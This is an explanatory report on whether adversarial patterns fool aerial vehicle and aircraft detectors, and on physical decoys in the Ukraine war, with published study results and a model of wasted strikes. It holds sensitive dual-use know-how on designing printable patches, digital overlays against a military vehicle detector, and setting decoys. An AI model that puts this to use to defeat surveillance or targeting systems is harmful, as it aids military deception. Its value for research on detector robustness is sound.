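width of the patch in pixels = width of the patch ÷ ground covered by one pixel

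The table applies this to a patch one metre square. The last column gives the number of design elements that blend into each pixel if the design is 160 elements wide, like the smaller RAND patches.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Width of the patch | Pixels in the whole patch | Elements blended into each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm (the satellite images) | 3.3 pixels | 11 | 2,304 |
| 15 cm (the aircraft images) | 6.7 pixels | 44 | 576 |
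| 5.6 cm (a simulated drone at 40 m) | 17.9 pixels | 319 | 80 |

At 30 centimetres per pixel, the patch can show at most about three stripes, because each stripe needs its own pixel. If a drone descends from 80 metres to 40, each pixel covers half the width of ground, so the camera records the patch with four times as many pixels. These counts are upper limits on the visible detail, since lenses, movement, haze and video compression blur the picture further.

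Viewing a pattern at an angle also reduces the number of pixels it covers in the image. A flat patch on a vehicle's roof appears half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from directly above, and about a third as long from 70 degrees. It keeps its full width but covers fewer rows of pixels.

Printing then changes the colours that are left, as Shrestha and colleagues found with their colour chart. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a test, not specific to aerial images, in which digital patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed copies lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect. On average, 99.34% of the pixels in a printed patch differed from the digital original, and pixel values also varied from moment to moment under controlled conditions.

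### Designing for the height in advance

A deceiver who knows this could compute a pattern made of large blocks of printable colour. Shrestha and colleagues did this for their simulated roof patches, and during the computation they blurred the design to match the detail a drone at about 40 metres would record.

The most detailed results are for SegFormer-B0, a network that outlines each vehicle instead of drawing a box around it as a detector would. The researchers had full access to the network when they computed the patch. In views from nearly straight above, the patch made the network miss 69% of vehicles from below 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres, 7% from 40 to 50 metres and 4% from higher up. An ordinary design of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline was specific to the computed pattern. The patch also failed at every angle beyond 60 degrees from the vertical,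 partly because the team had computed it only for views within 8 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with the share of vehicles missed ranging from 11% to 17%.

The patch showed no comparable decline against the four detectors in the same simulation, because it had barely outperformed the ordinary design to begin with.

A further experiment points to a cause unrelated to cameras. The researchers computed a separate patch for each of 24 overhead views of pickups. All 24 patches succeeded, with or without the limits on colour and detail that make a patch printable. A single printable patch for use on any vehicle succeeded in 10 of the 24 views, and a single patch without those limits succeeded in 14. Requiring one patch to work on any vehicle therefore reduced success more than requiring it to be printable. A deceiver in the field always needs such a general patch, since nobody can print a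 new one for each photograph the other side is about to take.

### An attack that bypasses the printer and the camera

An experiment by the Dutch research organisation TNO helps to separate distance from loss of detail. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked a YOLOv3 detector of military vehicles, to which they had full access. They computed a faint pattern the size of the whole picture and added it digitally to each recorded video frame, without printing anything. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, which most people would not notice.

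The videos came from a public collection and show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the videos show it from every side and in different parts of the frame. The collection covers ranges of 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the team used those up to 4,500.

The attack hardly depended on the range or the vehicle. A pattern computed only from thermal images at 1,500 metres reduced mAP at the other ranges from 0.55 to 0.07 on average. Randomly shuffling the same pixel values left mAP at 0.46, so most of the drop came from how the pixels were arranged. The detector's complete failure at 4,500 metres means little, because its mAP there was only 0.10 before the attack. A pattern computed from two vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, also worked against the seven others. It cut mAP by 97%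 in daytime thermal images, and equivalent patterns cut it by 87% in thermal images at night and by 75% in visible light.

Such an attack requires access to the camera or its data, so it is closer to computer intrusion than to camouflage. But it shows that distance alone does not protect a detector. The overlay kept its full detail whether the tank was one kilometre away or four, whereas a sheet on the tank would have shrunk in the image along with it. The sceptics' argument therefore concerns what happens to a pattern between printing and capture in an image, and does not imply that detectors resist computed patterns in general.

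The overlay's effect depended on the kind of image. When van Lier and colleagues used a pattern from one camera or time of day on another, it cut mAP by only 2 to 42%. Patterns from visible light applied to thermal images were the weakest. The change of detector may explain part of the lost effect, because the team had trained a separate one for each kind of video. Either way, an attacker who prepares for a daylight camera can't count on fooling a thermal one.

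### A patch is also an object

Even a patch that still works when photographed can be easier to find than the vehicle. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, measured this in an entirely digital test of 24 patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures. The test used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

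Van Etten made many of the patches partly transparent, hoping that faint ones would be harder to notice. At an opacity of 0.4, each pixel takes 40% of its colour from the patch and 60% from the vehicle beneath. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38 on average. Larger and more opaque patches worked better. The correlation with effect was 0.83 for size and 0.76 for opacity, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

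Van Etten then trained a second detector to find the patches themselves. Its average F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for detecting undisguised vehicles, so Van Etten describes the patches as on average 24% more detectable than the objects they hide (0.68 ÷ 0.55 = 1.24). By the same comparison, 19 of the 24 patches were easier to find than an undisguised vehicle. The comparison somewhat favours the patch detector, because the vehicle detector also had to tell vans from cars and trucks, and a wrong label counted as an error.

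The features that make a patch effective also make it easier to notice. A large, opaque patch hides the vehicle from the detector but is itself visible as a bright square, while a small, faint one escapes notice but barely protects the vehicle. Outdoors there are even fewer options, because a printed sheet is opaque and a faint pattern would have to match each vehicle's paint.

The exceptions are two black-and-white patches, on which the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was also the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, with an F1 of 0.25. Van Etten suspects that the two differed too much from the ten patches on which the patch detector had trained. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten's account for general readers, also describes an earlier trial in which a detector trained on ten published patches found those same ten almost perfectly, with an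 F1 of 0.999. So software finds patches easily mainly when it has trained on similar ones.

### Results from lower heights

The sceptics have to account for one outdoor success, in which Du and colleagues used printed patterns to lower the objectness scores of real cars by 25 to 85%, seen from 40 and 60 metres. Their drone and balcony were no more than half as high as the RAND drone. They computed the patterns to lower objectness, using photographs of the same street and car park taken from the same heights. They also matched the size of the pattern in those photographs to the size of the print, so their patterns never went through a fortyfold change of scale.

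These differences are enough to explain why one team succeeded and the other failed, so the desert test can't establish a general limit. But Du and colleagues knew the detector, the place and the height of the camera in advance, which a deceiver often wouldn't.

More recent work has added little evidence from full-size tests. Woo and Lee (2026) present outdoor results for three cars, but their table cites Du and colleagues and repeats that study's figures row for row. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count Woo and Lee's paper as one of two independent studies that found a gap between digital and physical results. Only its digital results are new, so it adds no evidence for or against the earlier field test.

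Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed patches physically, on two die-cast model vehicles photographed at distances equivalent to heights of about 20 to 50 metres. The patches succeeded in none of the 21 usable pairs of pictures. The only success came at a closer distance, outside the range the team had simulated. If the 21 pairs were independent, the result would rule out success rates above 13.3% with 95% confidence, but not the 12.1% that the team reports for simulated views from above. They warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

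Other recent tests also leave the question open. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) calls its physical experiments real-world tests, but they used 1:24 scale model cars. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found, using synthetic aerial images, that patterns became less effective as they became more practical to make. *VFACamou* (2026), however, reports that patterned clothing substantially lowers the detection of people by drones, and *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defences, describes printed patches on car roofs as a realistic danger to fixed cameras that watch traffic from above.

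Printed patterns seem more likely to work when they cover more pixels in the image. In satellite images, a patch the size of a car roof covers only a dozen pixels, which leaves almost nothing to design. A low-flying drone captures the same patch in far more pixels. Larger patterns also cover more pixels in satellite images. A sheet 20 metres wide under an aircraft would span 67 pixels even at 30 centimetres per pixel. The sceptics' case is therefore weaker against the ground patterns of Lian and colleagues than against roof patches.

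Hartnett and colleagues concede that better patches might work against some detectors, but they suspect that no patch would work in a wide range of conditions, however much effort went into it. They also argue that a computed pattern is worth using only if it does at least as well as ordinary camouflage or a simple decoy, which need no calculation or access to a detector. They left that comparison to future work because their project was limited in scope.

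## The case that a false target in the right place is enough

Hartnett and colleagues left open whether a computed pattern can do as well as a simple decoy. Many people who make and use decoys in the war in Ukraine see no need for the pattern, because they expect a rough imitation to draw fire if it stands where the opponent expects a real target. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, notes in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) that drones have made large equipment hard to hide. This strengthens their case, since an army that can't hide its launchers can still put false ones around them.

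### Rubber, plywood and scrap

Viktor Talanov, a former bouncy castle designer, now designs inflatable decoys of weapons, including an M270 rocket launcher and an Abrams tank. According to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, soldiers can inflate most of his models in minutes, which limits their time in the open, and can move them easily. A heat source makes the model look warm to a thermal camera.

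Forces News adds that the heat makes the model resemble the real thing on radar, but this confuses two sensors. Radar picks up reflected radio waves, so a rubber decoy needs metal or reflectors to show up properly, whatever its temperature. An opponent who listens for radio signals will detect a decoy radar only if it has a transmitter. A decoy can therefore fool one kind of sensor and fail with another. Militarnyi reports that the Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises models that it says imitate both heat and radio signals.

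Ukrainian workshops also build decoys from wood, metal and scrap. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, said in August 2023 that it had made more than 250 decoy radars and howitzers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). Other Ukrainians disguised a truck as a HIMARS rocket launcher, and an insider said only the sound of its gear changes gave it away. Ukrainian forces moved such trucks around, which also exposed the spotters who reported them to the Russians.

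Britain sends Ukraine up to 30 flat-packed decoys with each real vehicle. They look realistic from as close as 25 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times*, which relays a British newspaper's report on the team that designs them. The United States has supplied old F-16 fighters that can't fly, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* suggests that these training aids could double as decoys. Decoy drones look the same as armed ones on radar, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*, but this deception doesn't depend on the surroundings in an image.

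### What the setting adds

A howitzer alone in a meadow would look odd. A decoy gun should stand in an imitation firing position with ammunition boxes, camouflage nets and vehicle tracks, according to the defence news site Zona Militar. Decoy aircraft look more real if they are arranged believably and moved often.

A rough outline may be enough on an aircraft stand, as it was in the firing position of the earlier example, because few other objects of that size appear there. Tracks leading up to a vague shape are a sign that something heavy drove there. A net over part of the shape covers details that are hard to copy and suggests that somebody thought the object worth hiding.

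Gauss sells an extreme version of this, inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters that give off heat as if they had equipment inside. They provide the setting without an imitation vehicle. An analyst might believe a vehicle is hidden inside, but a vehicle detector would normally find nothing to put a box around.

Some signs of a real position are harder to fake. Even a well-hidden Ukrainian position gradually develops footpaths, according to *Без права на ошибку* (2026), a report on a Russian drone unit published in Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper. Generator heat, the glint of a tablet screen and drone take-offs also give it away, and the unit strikes when several such signs point to one spot.

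Russian troops also build whole false sites. In Верпета's *Боец ВС РФ рассказал, как выставляют ложные цели для атак ВСУ* (2026), a senior member of a Russian radar crew says that they put false targets both near the real radar and far from it, and set up false positions and headquarters. УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) reports that others have placed mannequins in false firing positions. A decoy near the real radar is in a convincing place but attracts drones to the area. A more distant one avoids that problem but has less around it to make it believable.

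Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists decoys and camouflage among lawful ruses of war. It also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by pretending to have civilian or other protected status, so soldiers may not attack from a vehicle disguised as an ambulance.

### The argument for "good enough" decoys

Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers, make a detailed case for decoys in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Their main example is the Patriot, the American system that Ukraine uses against ballistic missiles. Ukrainian units imitate its radar and launchers with painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment.

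The officers recommend "medium-fidelity" decoys, which look real to a drone at altitude but not necessarily close up. They argue that jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so an expensive, perfect copy is rarely necessary. Low resolution ruins a printed pattern but helps a decoy, because it blurs seams and badly copied parts while preserving the outline. The decoy also needs to work only for a while, because by the time the Russians recognize it in their footage, the real unit has had time to fire or move.

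The officers say that a decoy's success depends on how troops behave as well as on how it looks. Strict limits on transmissions from the real units make decoys more plausible, presumably because a silent decoy radar would look suspicious if the real ones transmitted regularly. A team has to stay near the decoy and move the false radar, launchers and support equipment, so that drone footage shows the routine of a working unit. After a strike, the team tends to the damaged decoy, which misleads the Russians into believing they hit a real unit.

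Commanders near the front also need authority to use decoys as they see fit. Ukrainian brigades and even batteries often run their own decoys. An American Patriot battery would in practice need approval from a division or corps, and it lacks the equipment and training to use decoys. The officers want the US Army to provide the authority, equipment and training.

Proponents of decoys cite Russian claims as evidence that decoys work. Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025, and they claimed up to five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots, so some of the claims must be false unless the Russians were counting single launchers or radars. Strikes on decoys could explain the false claims, but armies also exaggerate for propaganda and mistake damage for destruction. The figures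 therefore don't show how many strikes hit decoys.

The officers expect their argument to hold against opponents with better sensors than Russia's, because jamming and limits on processing and staff would hamper those opponents too. That is plausible, but an opponent with sharp images and time for a second look would recognize more of the decoys. The officers also write that weapons with automatic target recognition add to the need for medium-fidelity decoys, but they cite no test of such software.

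### The mock F-16 at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what looked like an F-16 at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. Charter 97's *The AFU Tricked The Russians Into A Trap With F-16s* (2026) reports that Russian propaganda outlets celebrated a successful strike on a fighter. But Rubicon, the Russian drone unit responsible, described its target as a mock-up for training technical staff. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) quotes the unit's post and reports that outside analysts had noticed a wrongly shaped air intake and drooping wings.

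Nobody in these accounts claims that Ukraine lost a working F-16, but the accounts differ on what the drone hit. SOFX quotes an X user who said that Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group, had built the target from plywood. *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) calls it inflatable in the headline but only a "full-scale mock-up" in the text. Newdick (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video*, leaves open whether it was a decoy or a training aid. It seems more likely to have been a purpose-built imitation than one of Ukraine's retired F-16s, which would have had a genuine air intake.

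The strike doesn't prove that the drone's operators mistook the mock-up for a real jet. They reportedly controlled the BM-35 in real time over the Starlink satellite network, so they could probably watch the target during the approach. They may have recognized the mock-up only afterwards, or they may have known what it was and hit it anyway. Российская газета describes a drone unit whose recruits practice by attacking known decoys when they have found no enemy troops and the battery is running low.

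An F-16 on an airfield looks natural in a picture, but Charter 97 calls Kanatove defunct and says it has had no real fighters for a long time. UNITED24 Media quotes another X user, who remarked that Ukraine never leaves its real aircraft in the open like that. An intelligence officer could use this information to dismiss the target, but a detector that works from the image alone can't.

Russian drones have hit other imitations. Zona Militar reports that a Lancet drone struck a mock Su-25 attack aircraft at the Dolgintsevo airbase. Forces News describes a Russian video in which a drone homes in on an apparent M270 launcher that was one of Talanov's inflatables. Both cases are further evidence that decoys draw munitions, though it is again unclear what the operators believed.

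### A launcher that the Russians wanted Ukraine to see

Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy of the Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher, and published a video of it. Russian troops had left the dummy in plain view. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, said they often set up real firing positions close to such dummies and hide those positions much better. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published by Defense Express in December 2026, takes its details from the brigade and Falin.

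When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon responsible, and the first one they find may be a dummy. Falin described a similar trick in which the Russians disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired. The working tank stood in a better camouflaged shelter nearby.

In these cases the shot makes the decoy believable. The operators know from the shot that there is a weapon somewhere in the area, so they may accept the first object that fits and then stop searching.

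A detector can keep searching after it finds a dummy launcher, and put one box around the dummy and another around the real launcher. The dummy therefore gives the real launcher little protection from the software, which will miss the real launcher only if that launcher's own camouflage is good enough. But the dummy can still mislead a person who reads the results and acts on the most obvious box.

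The brigade had recognized this dummy by the time it published the video. An army can't report a decoy that it still mistakes for a real weapon, so nobody can work out a success rate from such videos.

### Russia's purchases of Chinese inflatables

In November 2026, the British newspaper The Telegraph reported finding inflatable aircraft, tanks, artillery and air defence systems for sale on Chinese and Russian websites. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Militarnyi's summary. Sellers offered custom models, and some listed hundreds of completed orders. These details come from the sellers' advertisements, but The Telegraph also noted earlier confirmation that Russia uses at least some Chinese decoys. Russian media reported that the country spent at least 48 million roubles on inflatable decoys in 2021, the year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

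The size of the trade is much less certain. The Telegraph found that Russia had imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods since the invasion under a customs code that makers of inflatable decoys use. Militarnyi points out that the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, and Life.ru's *Пушки, танки и бассейны* (2026), a Russian rebuttal, adds that it includes inflatable swimming pools. But Life.ru doesn't deny that Russia uses decoys, objecting only that the practice isn't new.

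The caveat can easily get lost. Brüggmann (2026), citing the trade data company Import Genius, writes in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of imitation weapons, mostly from China. At about 91 roubles to the euro, that is 10 billion roubles, so this is probably the same total with the pools included. The figure is best treated as an upper limit on spending under that code. Even 1% of it would buy 1,100 decoys at 1,000 euros each.

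Forces News reports that people don't consider Chinese decoys very convincing. If the argument for "good enough" decoys is right, this matters little when a drone sees the decoys from far away in a believable place. None of these reports gives the number of Chinese decoys that Ukraine has attacked.

### How many strikes decoys can absorb

A short formula shows how the number of decoys and their quality combine:

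share of strikes wasted = D × a ÷ (D × a + r)

D is the number of decoys for each real target, and a and r are the shares of decoys and real targets that the attacker accepts as real. The attacker strikes each object it accepts once. Suppose that D is 3, a is 60% and r is 80%. For each real target, the attacker then makes an average of 1.8 strikes on decoys (3 × 0.6) and 0.8 on real targets, so about 69% of its strikes are wasted (1.8 ÷ 2.6). The table varies these invented numbers.

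| Case | Decoys per real target | Decoys accepted | Real targets accepted | Strikes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Same decoys in unlikely places | 3 | 10% | 80% | 27% |
| Fewer decoys | 1 | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| Very many poor decoys | 30 | 5% | 80% | 65% |
| More suspicious attacker | 3 | 30% | 50% | 64% |

The second row shows how much a good setting could help if it raises acceptance from 10% to 60%. The fourth uses Britain's maximum of 30 decoys per vehicle. With that many, even decoys that rarely fool the attacker waste most of its strikes. In the last row, a more careful attacker accepts half as many decoys as before, but it still wastes nearly as large a share of its strikes and now leaves half of the real targets alone. Doubt therefore helps the defender even when the attacker recognizes many of the decoys.

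A strike wasted on a decoy saves a real launcher only when the attacker is short of munitions or time. In the starting example, with 10 real launchers and 30 decoys, the attacker accepts 8 launchers and 18 decoys as targets. If it has 26 munitions, it strikes all 8 launchers. If it has only 13 and chooses among the accepted targets at random, it hits 4 launchers on average.

Prices often favour the defender. A Ukrainian long-range strike drone costs about $200,000, according to the Lithuanian news site Respublica. If one hits an inflatable aircraft that cost $500, Ukraine has spent 400 times as much as Russia. Against cheaper weapons, the advantage shrinks or disappears. The Russian unit in Российская газета's report mostly attacks decoys with captured drones, which cost it almost nothing. The price of a decoy also leaves out the work and danger for the soldiers who set it up and tend it.

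### The untested link to detectors

These accounts concern people who watch video and choose targets. An experimenter could test whether the setting also makes a detector accept a decoy by photographing the same decoy on an aircraft stand and in an empty field, then comparing the detector's scores. None of the accounts cites such a test, and the experiments on context by Zlotnikov, Aghakishiyeva and their colleagues did not use decoys, so the claim that a believable setting helps a crude decoy fool a detector is an inference.

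It is reasonable to think that a false target in the right place is enough to fool a detector, since Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors missed more objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. But they tested genuine objects in the wrong places, and a detector that misses more trucks there won't necessarily mistake more decoys for trucks in normal places.

The effect of the setting probably also depends on how realistic the decoy is. If a detector reports an inflatable tank that looks real from 25 metres, it may be responding mainly to the shape and might report the same tank in a meadow. Similarly, the detector that Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tested still found most seals when they were away from the ice. The setting should matter most for a crude decoy whose score is already close to the detection threshold.

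## Does a pattern work better on the vehicle or around it?

Lian and colleagues put their patterns on the ground because it has more room than an aircraft. But in the one outdoor test that succeeded with real cars, patches on the roofs lowered the detector's scores more than strips on the road did. A pattern on the ground can work only through context, so its success is evidence that the detector relies on background. A patch on the vehicle is less clear evidence of this, because it also covers part of the vehicle and may work even against a detector that ignores the surroundings.

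### Small patches on aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues made an early comparison of patches on an aircraft and patches around it. They wanted an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over anything as large as an aircraft. A patch that covers most of the aircraft has no advantage over a net, so they tried small ones. They pasted the patches into satellite images and tested them against the YOLOv2 detector.

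The team treated YOLOv2's detections on the unaltered images as correct, so average precision (AP) started at 100%. They also tested a control patch of random colours at each size and position. The sizes in the table are relative to the box around the aircraft.

| Patch | Width and height | AP with random colours | AP with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% of the box | 52.3% | 5.6% |
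| Small, on the aircraft | 10% of the box | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% of the box | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch on the aircraft had two effects of about the same size. Covering part of the aircraft, as any patch there would, caused a drop of 47.7 points, and the computed pattern caused a further drop of 46.7. Beside the aircraft, a random patch caused a drop of only 1 point, and the computed pattern caused a further drop of 15.7. Apart from covering, then, the pattern's effect was about three times as large on the aircraft as beside it.

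The small patch is the strongest evidence for this position. It covers only 1% of the box and hides almost nothing, so random colours barely lowered AP, but the computed pattern lowered it by 56 points more than that. Two smaller patches with about the same total area did no better than one, and a less colourful version did much worse. A patch also worked best at the size the team had computed it for. When they shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it beat random colours by only 23.6 points.

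The team did not print any patches, and YOLOv2 was the weakest detector in the later tests by Lian and colleagues. A single patch on one side of an aircraft also makes little use of the surroundings.

### One method in both positions

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared patches on aircraft with patches beside them, using ten detectors. They computed a separate set of patches for each position and adjusted the size and distance to each aircraft. The paper introduced APPA, the method they later compared with their background sheets.

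In the digital test, the result for YOLOv2 agreed with the Dutch result, but most other detectors gave the opposite result. When the team tested each patch on the detector used to compute it, the patch beside the aircraft did better on seven of the ten detectors, including all five versions of YOLOv5. On detectors that weren't used to compute the patch, the one beside the aircraft did better in 66 of 90 pairings.

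Random patches on the aircraft left AP between 76% and 97%, so covering part of the aircraft explains little of the drop in most cases. The team did not test random patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch there covers nothing. Their later experiment with a cola bottle undermines that reasoning, because plain noise behind the bottle hid it from some detectors.

The order changed in the printed tests. Lian and colleagues tested APPA patches with the same 18 model aircraft that they placed on background sheets, and the patch on the aircraft did better on 14 of the 16 detectors for which they give detailed white-box results. The table covers the six detectors with figures from both tests. The digital columns give AP and the others give mean confidence, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

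| Detector | Digital, on | Digital, beside | Model, on | Model, beside | Model, full sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6.3% | 20.7% | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2% | 64.5% | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv5n | 83.9% | 39.4% | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.9% | 30.3% | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| SSD | 25.1% | 44.6% | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Swin Transformer | 73.6% | 57.9% | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |

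A printed patch beside the aircraft hardly worked, with mean confidence staying between 0.60 and 0.97 across the 16 detectors. The full sheet also left the aircraft uncovered, but it beat both kinds of APPA patch on every detector. A pattern on the ground can therefore work well, at least in tests with models, if it surrounds the target. The shorter conference paper by Lian and colleagues repeats averages from this test, so it is not separate evidence.

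### A roof patch and three strips

Du and colleagues made the only outdoor comparison. They used a YOLOv3 detector trained first on everyday photographs and then on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. It reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.50 on test images of the same kind.

The team computed two designs for this detector. One was a roof patch, a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground along three sides of the car. The strips used almost twice as much paper, 1.9 square metres against 1.0, but the team liked them because they leave the car unaltered and a driver can park between them.

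The team filmed the side street from the balcony at 40 metres and a car park from the drone at 60 metres, and computed separate patches for each place. They used no strips for the car park because the cars were so close together that a strip around one would have covered its neighbours.

In the digital test on the street, the strips did better, reducing the objectness score by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the roof patch. For the outdoor test, the team printed the designs on coated paper and filmed a grey, a white and a blue car. The table gives the car's average score with the patch as a percentage of its average score without it, so 25% means the car kept a quarter of its original score.

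| Place | Car | Light | Motion | Score kept, roof patch | Score kept, strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Sun | Parked | 25% | 43% |
| Street | Grey | Shade | Parked | 26% | not tested |
| Street | Grey | Both | Moving | 34% | not tested |
| Street | White | Sun | Parked | 29% | 75% |
| Street | White | Shade | Parked | 20% | not tested |
| Street | White | Both | Moving | 29% | not tested |
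| Car park | Grey | Sun | Parked | 51% | not tested |
| Car park | White | Sun | Parked | 75% | not tested |
| Car park | Blue | Shade | Parked | 21% | not tested |

The roof patch worked better than the strips outdoors. On the street, it left cars with 20 to 34% of their score, while the strips left them with 43 and 75%. But only two rows compare the designs on the same car in the same conditions, so the ranking depends on two parked cars in the sun. Although the team filmed thousands of frames, successive frames of one parked car are nearly identical and add little independent evidence.

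The test location affected the score about as much as whether the pattern was on the car or around it. On the street, the white car kept 29% of its score under a roof patch and 75% between the strips. In the car park, it also kept 75% under a roof patch. The greater height in the car park may explain the difference between the roof patch results, but so may the different patch or surroundings. If the team had tested roof patches only in the car park and strips only on the street, the two designs would have looked about equally good in the sun.

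A single picture can make the method look more effective than it is on average. The car whose score fell from 0.914 to 0.288 between the strips kept 32% of its original score in that image, a lower share than the average for either car.

These ratios also don't show how often the detector missed a car. Suppose a car scores 0.9 without a pattern and the threshold is 0.5. A pattern that leaves 43% of that score lowers it to 0.39, so the detector no longer reports the car, but one that leaves 75% lowers it only to about 0.68, and the detector still reports it. Du and colleagues give detection rates at different thresholds only for the roof patches.

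### A second digital test

Woo and Lee tested the same two designs digitally. Their outdoor results are the same as those of Du and colleagues, including the total number of frames, so only their digital tests are a replication.

For objectness, the new results are close to the earlier ones. Woo and Lee also tried a version with only two strips, one on each side of the car. Without any pattern, the detector's mAP was 56.2%.

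| Design | mAP, computed | mAP, random | Objectness cut, computed | Objectness cut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 6.0% | 20.0% | 72.6% | 29.1% |
| Three strips | 7.5% | 27.3% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Two strips | 10.9% | 39.7% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

The three strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch did, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. The objectness figure compares each car's score before and after the pattern is added, while mAP also depends on whether the box fits the car and on how many false alarms score higher than real cars. If a patch makes the detector draw its box around only half the car, mAP can fall even though the score stays high.

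The difference of 1.5 points in mAP is too small to show which placement works better, and Du and colleagues report in a supplement that the strips did better on average precision too. The digital evidence for cars therefore favours the strips, though not on every measure.

The choice of measure also affects another of Woo and Lee's conclusions. They trained some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow and concluded that this did not help. In all six comparisons, the weather-trained patches did no better on objectness but did better on mAP. Du and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, and their average precision results supported it.

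### How much a random pattern achieves

Random patterns caused much of the accuracy loss that optimized ones did. A roof patch of random colours lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, which is 72% of the drop caused by the optimized patch. Random strips around the car lowered it to 27.3%, or 59% of the drop caused by the optimized strips. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimized patterns caused most of the loss, not the mere presence of a patch. Their mAP figures don't support this, but their objectness figures do, since random patterns account for 40% of the reduction in objectness on the roof and 24% around the car.

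The same columns show that computing the pattern helped more with the three strips around the car than with the roof patch. The computed pattern lowered mAP by 20 points more than random colours did on the strips, and by 14 points more on the roof. Its advantage in objectness was also larger on the strips (65 points against 44). A roof patch gets part of its effect by covering the car, while the strips depend more on their pattern. Adhikari and colleagues found the reverse for aircraft, but they put a single patch on one side of the target, whereas Woo and Lee's strips enclosed three sides.

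Covering part of the vehicle mattered even more for the roof patches in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Kong, Liang and Ren, 2024). The team used an image generator to keep each patch's colours close to those of sand or grass, so that people would be less likely to notice it. In their digital test, each patch covered 30% of the vehicle. Patches of random colours reduced mAP to between 11% and 26% of its normal level, depending on the detector. Matched patches reduced it to between 4% and 12% on the detector they were made for, so random colours produced 83 to 94% of the drop that matched patches did. The team also photographed a toy car on grass, where the detector's mAP was 27.4 with a matched patch and 30.8 with a more garish one. The difference is small and the car was a toy, but the result suggests that a less conspicuous patch need not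 be weaker.

In other experiments, random patterns hid few vehicles. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, covered whole simulated vehicles with a pattern and counted how many the detectors then missed, minus any they newly found. Random patterns hid 1 to 4% of the vehicles in one simulation and 16 to 20% in a more realistic one. Computed patterns without practical limits hid 96% in the first simulation and 70% in the second. When the team kept the windows clear and allowed only coarse blocks in five fixed colours, the computed patterns hid 13% and 45%.

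Differences in scoring probably explain much of this disagreement. Kong and colleagues used a strict version of mAP, which penalizes boxes that fit the car loosely. The detectors in the simulations marked only the centre of each vehicle, so they could not be penalized for loose boxes. A random patch may often distort the box without hiding the car. That is little help to someone who wants the car to go undetected, since an analyst would still see a box in roughly the right place.

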